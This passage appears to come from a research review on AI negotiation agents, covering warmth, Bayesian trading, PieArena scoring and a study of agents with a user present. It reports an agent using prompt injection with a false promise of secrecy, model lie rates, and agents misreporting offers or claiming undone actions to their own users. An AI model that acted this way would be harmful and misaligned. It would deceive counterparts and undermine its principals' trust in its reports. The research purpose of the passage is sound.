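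An agent called "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. Its instructions told it to thank its counterpart sincerely in about every second message. They also suggested that it claim to run a group of 21,000 people, mostly students, who might buy tables, and then offer the seller $0. An agent that followed this advice would sound warm while making promises it couldn't keep.

In one chair negotiation, the seller, Mr. Nice Guy, first asked for $100. The buyer replied that a similar chair cost $120 at a local store. This was a reason to hold firm or even ask for more, but Mr. Nice Guy thanked the buyer and lowered its price to $90, then $85, then $80. Both sides were polite throughout, and the $20 the seller gave up went to the buyer.

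The average results were similar. When Vaccaro and colleagues accounted for both sides' traits, an agent with 60 more points of warmth scored about 105 points lower in a completed rental deal, and its counterpart scored about 101 points higher. Within a completed deal, warmth therefore seems to shift points from the warm agent to its counterpart. Across all negotiations, it benefits both sides because it goes with fewer breakdowns. However, the comparison of completed deals may understate how well warm agents bargained. They may have reached deals in some difficult negotiations where colder agents would have failed, and those deals may have been on poor terms.

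The agent "Therapist 2.0" shows why warmth is also a poor guide to motive. It was instructed to build rapport above all, then use whatever it learned to extract as much value as possible. It reached deals, claimed value, created value and left a good impression. It would count as cooperative under a definition based on expected joint gain, but not under one that required caring about the other side.

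Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. The agent falsely assured them that it wouldn't see their answers. This is prompt injection, text that tricks a model into treating an outsider's words as instructions. A coder who labelled the message by its form might record it as a request for information, which many coding schemes count as cooperative. The agent was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction.

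Curhan, one of the researchers, tells Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. If warmth works mainly by preventing walkouts, it should have little effect on a counterpart that would lose too much by walking out.

### Aggressive proposals that raise the total

Aggressive bargaining doesn't always lower the joint gain. Qian and colleagues, whose comparison of people and language models was discussed earlier, also tested Bayesian agents, which calculated their offers statistically. These agents bargained the most aggressively in the study and produced the highest joint gains.

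Groups of three players traded coloured chips. Each began with ten chips of each colour and had private values for every colour except green, which was worth $0.50 to everyone. A player could offer chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two could accept or reject. Each player made three proposals. The researchers had 216 people play 144 games, then gave groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Bayesian agents the same starting positions.

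The researchers measured each group's total gain as a share of the most it could have gained without leaving any player worse off. In the version with three colours, language-model agents reached 62% and people 59%. Across the versions, Bayesian agents averaged between 74% and 80%. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

GPT-4o made cautious, generous offers that other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. People made offers that seemed fairer, but their partners rejected more of them. Bayesian agents asked for a lot, and their partners often refused. Measuring cooperation by the share of proposals accepted would give the GPT-4o groups a high score and the Bayesian groups a low one, even though the Bayesian groups gained more in total.

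The structure of the game helps explain this. Suppose one player values a blue chip at $0.90 and another values it at $0.20. Each blue chip that moves from the second player to the first raises their combined total by $0.70, however many green chips the first player gives in return.

| Offer for blue chips | Gain for the buyer | Gain for the seller | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 green for 10 blue | $6.50 | $0.50 | $7.00 |
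| 8 green for 10 blue | $5.00 | $2.00 | $7.00 |
| 3 green for 2 blue | $0.30 | $1.10 | $1.40 |

The first offer is the most selfish and the last is the most generous, but the last wastes most of the possible gain because it trades so few chips.

Rejection also did little harm, because a player whose proposal failed lost only one turn. Bayesian agents even learned from refusals, because they ruled out any values that would have led the other players to accept. In the MIT competition, by contrast, negotiators who failed to agree lost the whole deal. A process score that penalises aggressive offers may therefore predict joint gains well in one game and badly in another, depending on how much a player loses when an offer is refused.

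Each group contained only one type of player, so the results don't show how GPT-4o's generous offers would fare against people or Bayesian agents. The language models also date from 2024.

### The size of the total and the share taken

Scoring how much value a pair creates separately from how they divide it would have avoided some of the confusion in the MIT results. Zhu and colleagues do this in PieArena. Besides efficiency, which is the joint gain as a share of the largest possible one, they calculate:

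share = one party's gain / joint gain

In the running example, the two numbers vary independently:

| Deal | Payoffs (A, B) | Efficiency | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split of both issues | 50, 50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| A gets everything | 100, 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| A gets all of delivery and half of the price | 85, 35 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| A gets delivery, B gets the price | 70, 70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

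To measure efficiency, the researchers had copies of the same model negotiate a job offer with each other, 20 times per model. They compared the results with those of 23 pairs of students from MBA negotiation courses, whose average efficiency was 0.874. Each model also played with a scaffold, which is extra software around the model. The scaffold made it keep track of what the other side seemed to want and set goals for each round. These are some of the results:

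| Model | Efficiency alone | Compared with students | Efficiency with scaffold | Compared with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | Higher | 0.970 | Higher |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | No clear difference | 0.941 | Higher |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | No clear difference | 0.962 | Higher |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | Lower | 0.895 | No clear difference |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | Lower | 0.903 | No clear difference |
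| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | Lower | 0.860 | No clear difference |

The researchers controlled whether an agent used PieArena's scaffold, so the gains for models such as Claude Opus 4.5 are good evidence that tracking the other side and planning can increase the joint gain. Planning trades didn't help in the car-purchase experiments. Perhaps PieArena's scaffold helped because it updates the agent's picture of the other side during the talks.

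For the leaderboard, which ranks models that negotiate against each other, Zhu and colleagues use the share. They estimate a skill for each model with this formula:

expected share = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the difference between the two models' skills, plus adjustments for which one spoke first and for any advantage built into the role. If the adjustments are zero and one model's skill is 0.4 higher, that model should take about 60% of the joint gain.

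This method uses more information than counting wins, but it scores every exercise as zero-sum, because one party's share can rise only if the other's falls. An agent that takes 60 points out of 100 scores better than one that takes 70 out of 140, even though the second agent and its partner both earn more points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the scaffold moved weaker models up the ranking in exercises with several issues because it helped them reason about joint agreements. The shares alone can't confirm this, since a model could also move up by claiming more of the same total.

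The researchers found that GPT-5 did at least as well as the trained students who negotiated against it. In one exercise, with 89 completed sessions, the two sides negotiated only the price of a property. The student was always the seller, so a difference in shares could partly reflect the role. In the other exercise, a job offer negotiation with 55 completed sessions, the researchers randomly assigned the roles. They also taught the students how to trade across issues just beforehand, which made it a harder test for GPT-5.

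PieArena also includes a behavioural profile of each model, covering instruction-following, calculation accuracy, lying and reputation. A judge assessed the lying, and the lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with roughly single digits to the low teens for xAI's models. Gemini 3 Pro lied far more than xAI's Grok-4, but this difference doesn't show in their efficiency scores, which were both significantly higher than the students' when the models negotiated with copies of themselves.

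### How agents behave when a user is present

Most benchmarks give an agent instructions and no further input, but in practice the person it represents may watch and give advice. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared the same negotiations with and without a user. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Both sides always used the same model, and only one side could have a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra.

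The agent's instructions included the user's preferences when no user was present. When a user was present, the agent had to ask about those preferences in a private conversation and get the user's approval for the final deal. The table shows how much more the user's side earned when the user was present.

| Game | What the parties negotiated | Change in payout |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | Price of one item | +35.8% |
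| Ultimatum | Division of $100 | +25.9% |
| Service Contract | Hourly rate and duration | +19.2% |
| Bike Sale | Price | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | Price | +1.4% |
| CaSiNo | Food, water and firewood | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Deal or No Deal | Books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

The average gain was 13.7%, ranging from 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, though the 1.7% gain could be due to chance. The gains came mainly from games in which a better price for one side is a worse price for the other. If two agents would normally split $100 evenly, a 26% gain would leave $63 for the side with a user and $37 for the other. Having a user made no clear difference in the two games with several kinds of item to trade. Pan and colleagues point out that success in these games also depends on finding trades that help both sides.

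Agents with a user made opening offers that were 0.30 standard deviations more extreme on average, but their openings were less extreme in Deal or No Deal. A single aggressiveness score for each model would hide this difference.

The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol look for what they call misaligned behaviour. An agent could misbehave towards its counterpart by misstating the negotiation so far, creating false urgency or proposing terms outside the game. It could misbehave towards its user by misreporting offers, claiming to have done things it hadn't or creating false urgency. One agent told its user that the counterpart had offered $52 when the offer was $48.

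The rate of misaligned behaviour towards counterparts roughly doubled when a user was present. Agents also misbehaved towards their own users in 14.3% of games. Neither kind of behaviour was correlated with the outcome, so even a precise outcome score would not have revealed either.

To find out which part of the user's involvement mattered, Pan and colleagues limited what the user could contribute:

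| User's involvement | Change in payout |
|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% |
| Gives advice only at the start | +7.0% |
| Sends only neutral stock replies | −0.3% |

The higher payouts depended on what the user said, but the misaligned behaviour persisted even when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and after the researchers controlled for the length of the conversation.

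Some of the behaviour counted as misaligned, such as misstating the last offer, may be a simple error, and some could even be helpful. One agent offered to lower its hourly rate in return for guaranteed follow-on work, which the judge would flag because follow-on work wasn't one of the permitted terms. In a real contract, that trade could increase the joint gain. A researcher interested in cooperation should therefore count false statements and creative proposals separately.

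The experiment also doesn't show what happens when both sides have users. If each user pushes for a better price, the gains may cancel out, while the misaligned behaviour could increase on both sides.

### Telling cause from association

Pan and colleagues controlled whether a user was present, so they can attribute the changes to the user's involvement. The MIT competition can't support the same kind of claim about warmth, because participants wrote their agents' instructions themselves. Although the agents all faced the same opponents, someone who thought to make an agent warm may also have known more about negotiation and given it better advice on offers.

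The link between words and deals is even harder to interpret. Vaccaro and colleagues found that thanks, questions and positive language were associated with deals, while long conversations were associated with impasses. But agreement itself shortens a conversation, as in the study of road space. Agents also tend to thank each other when they agree. Mr. Nice Guy's last message both accepts the buyer's offer and thanks the buyer. If many agents did this, thanks would predict deals even without influencing them.

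Suppose two agents each thank their counterpart once when they accept an offer and never otherwise. If one reaches a deal in 80% of its negotiations and the other in 40%, the first will score twice as high on gratitude, but telling the second to say thank you more often wouldn't produce more deals. Counting thanks only in the first few messages, among negotiations still open at that point, would avoid mistaking an effect of reaching a deal for a cause.

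Some experiments have assigned a style directly. In the road study, agents told to be fair agreed far more often than agents told to be aggressive. The researchers chose the instructions, so the difference is causal. But the instructions changed the agents' claims as well as their words, and incompatible claims were enough to prevent a deal. The same applies to the experiment in which GPT-4 was told to be cunning and insulting.

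TERMS-Bench came closer to isolating the effect of tone, but it can show only how a counterpart's tone affects an agent. It can't show the reverse because the counterpart's decisions don't depend on the agent's words.

A better test of warmth would vary tone and bargaining separately. Researchers could write two sets of bargaining instructions, one telling the agent to ask about priorities and propose trades, and the other telling it to state positions and defend them. A second model would then rewrite each message in a warm or cold tone without changing its offers or questions. Random assignment to the four combinations might give results like these invented ones for the running example, where a breakdown is worth 0:

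| Bargaining | Tone | Deal rate | Joint gain when they agree | Expected joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks and trades | Warm | 90% | 135 | 121.5 |
| Asks and trades | Cold | 80% | 135 | 108 |
| Defends positions | Warm | 85% | 105 | 89.3 |
| Defends positions | Cold | 65% | 105 | 68.3 |

In this case, a warm tone would prevent breakdowns but wouldn't improve the deals themselves, and it would matter more for agents that defend positions. If the competition's results were due entirely to better questions, the warm and cold rows would be the same.

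Researchers could also edit a single turn, as in the earlier comparison of B's question with B's threat. For example, when the buyer in the chair negotiation mentions the $120 store price, researchers could compare two replies that both ask for $100, only one of which thanks the buyer. If about 68% of negotiations end in a deal, as in the competition's chair exercise, they would need about 700 continuations of each reply for a difference of five percentage points in the deal rate to be two standard errors from zero.
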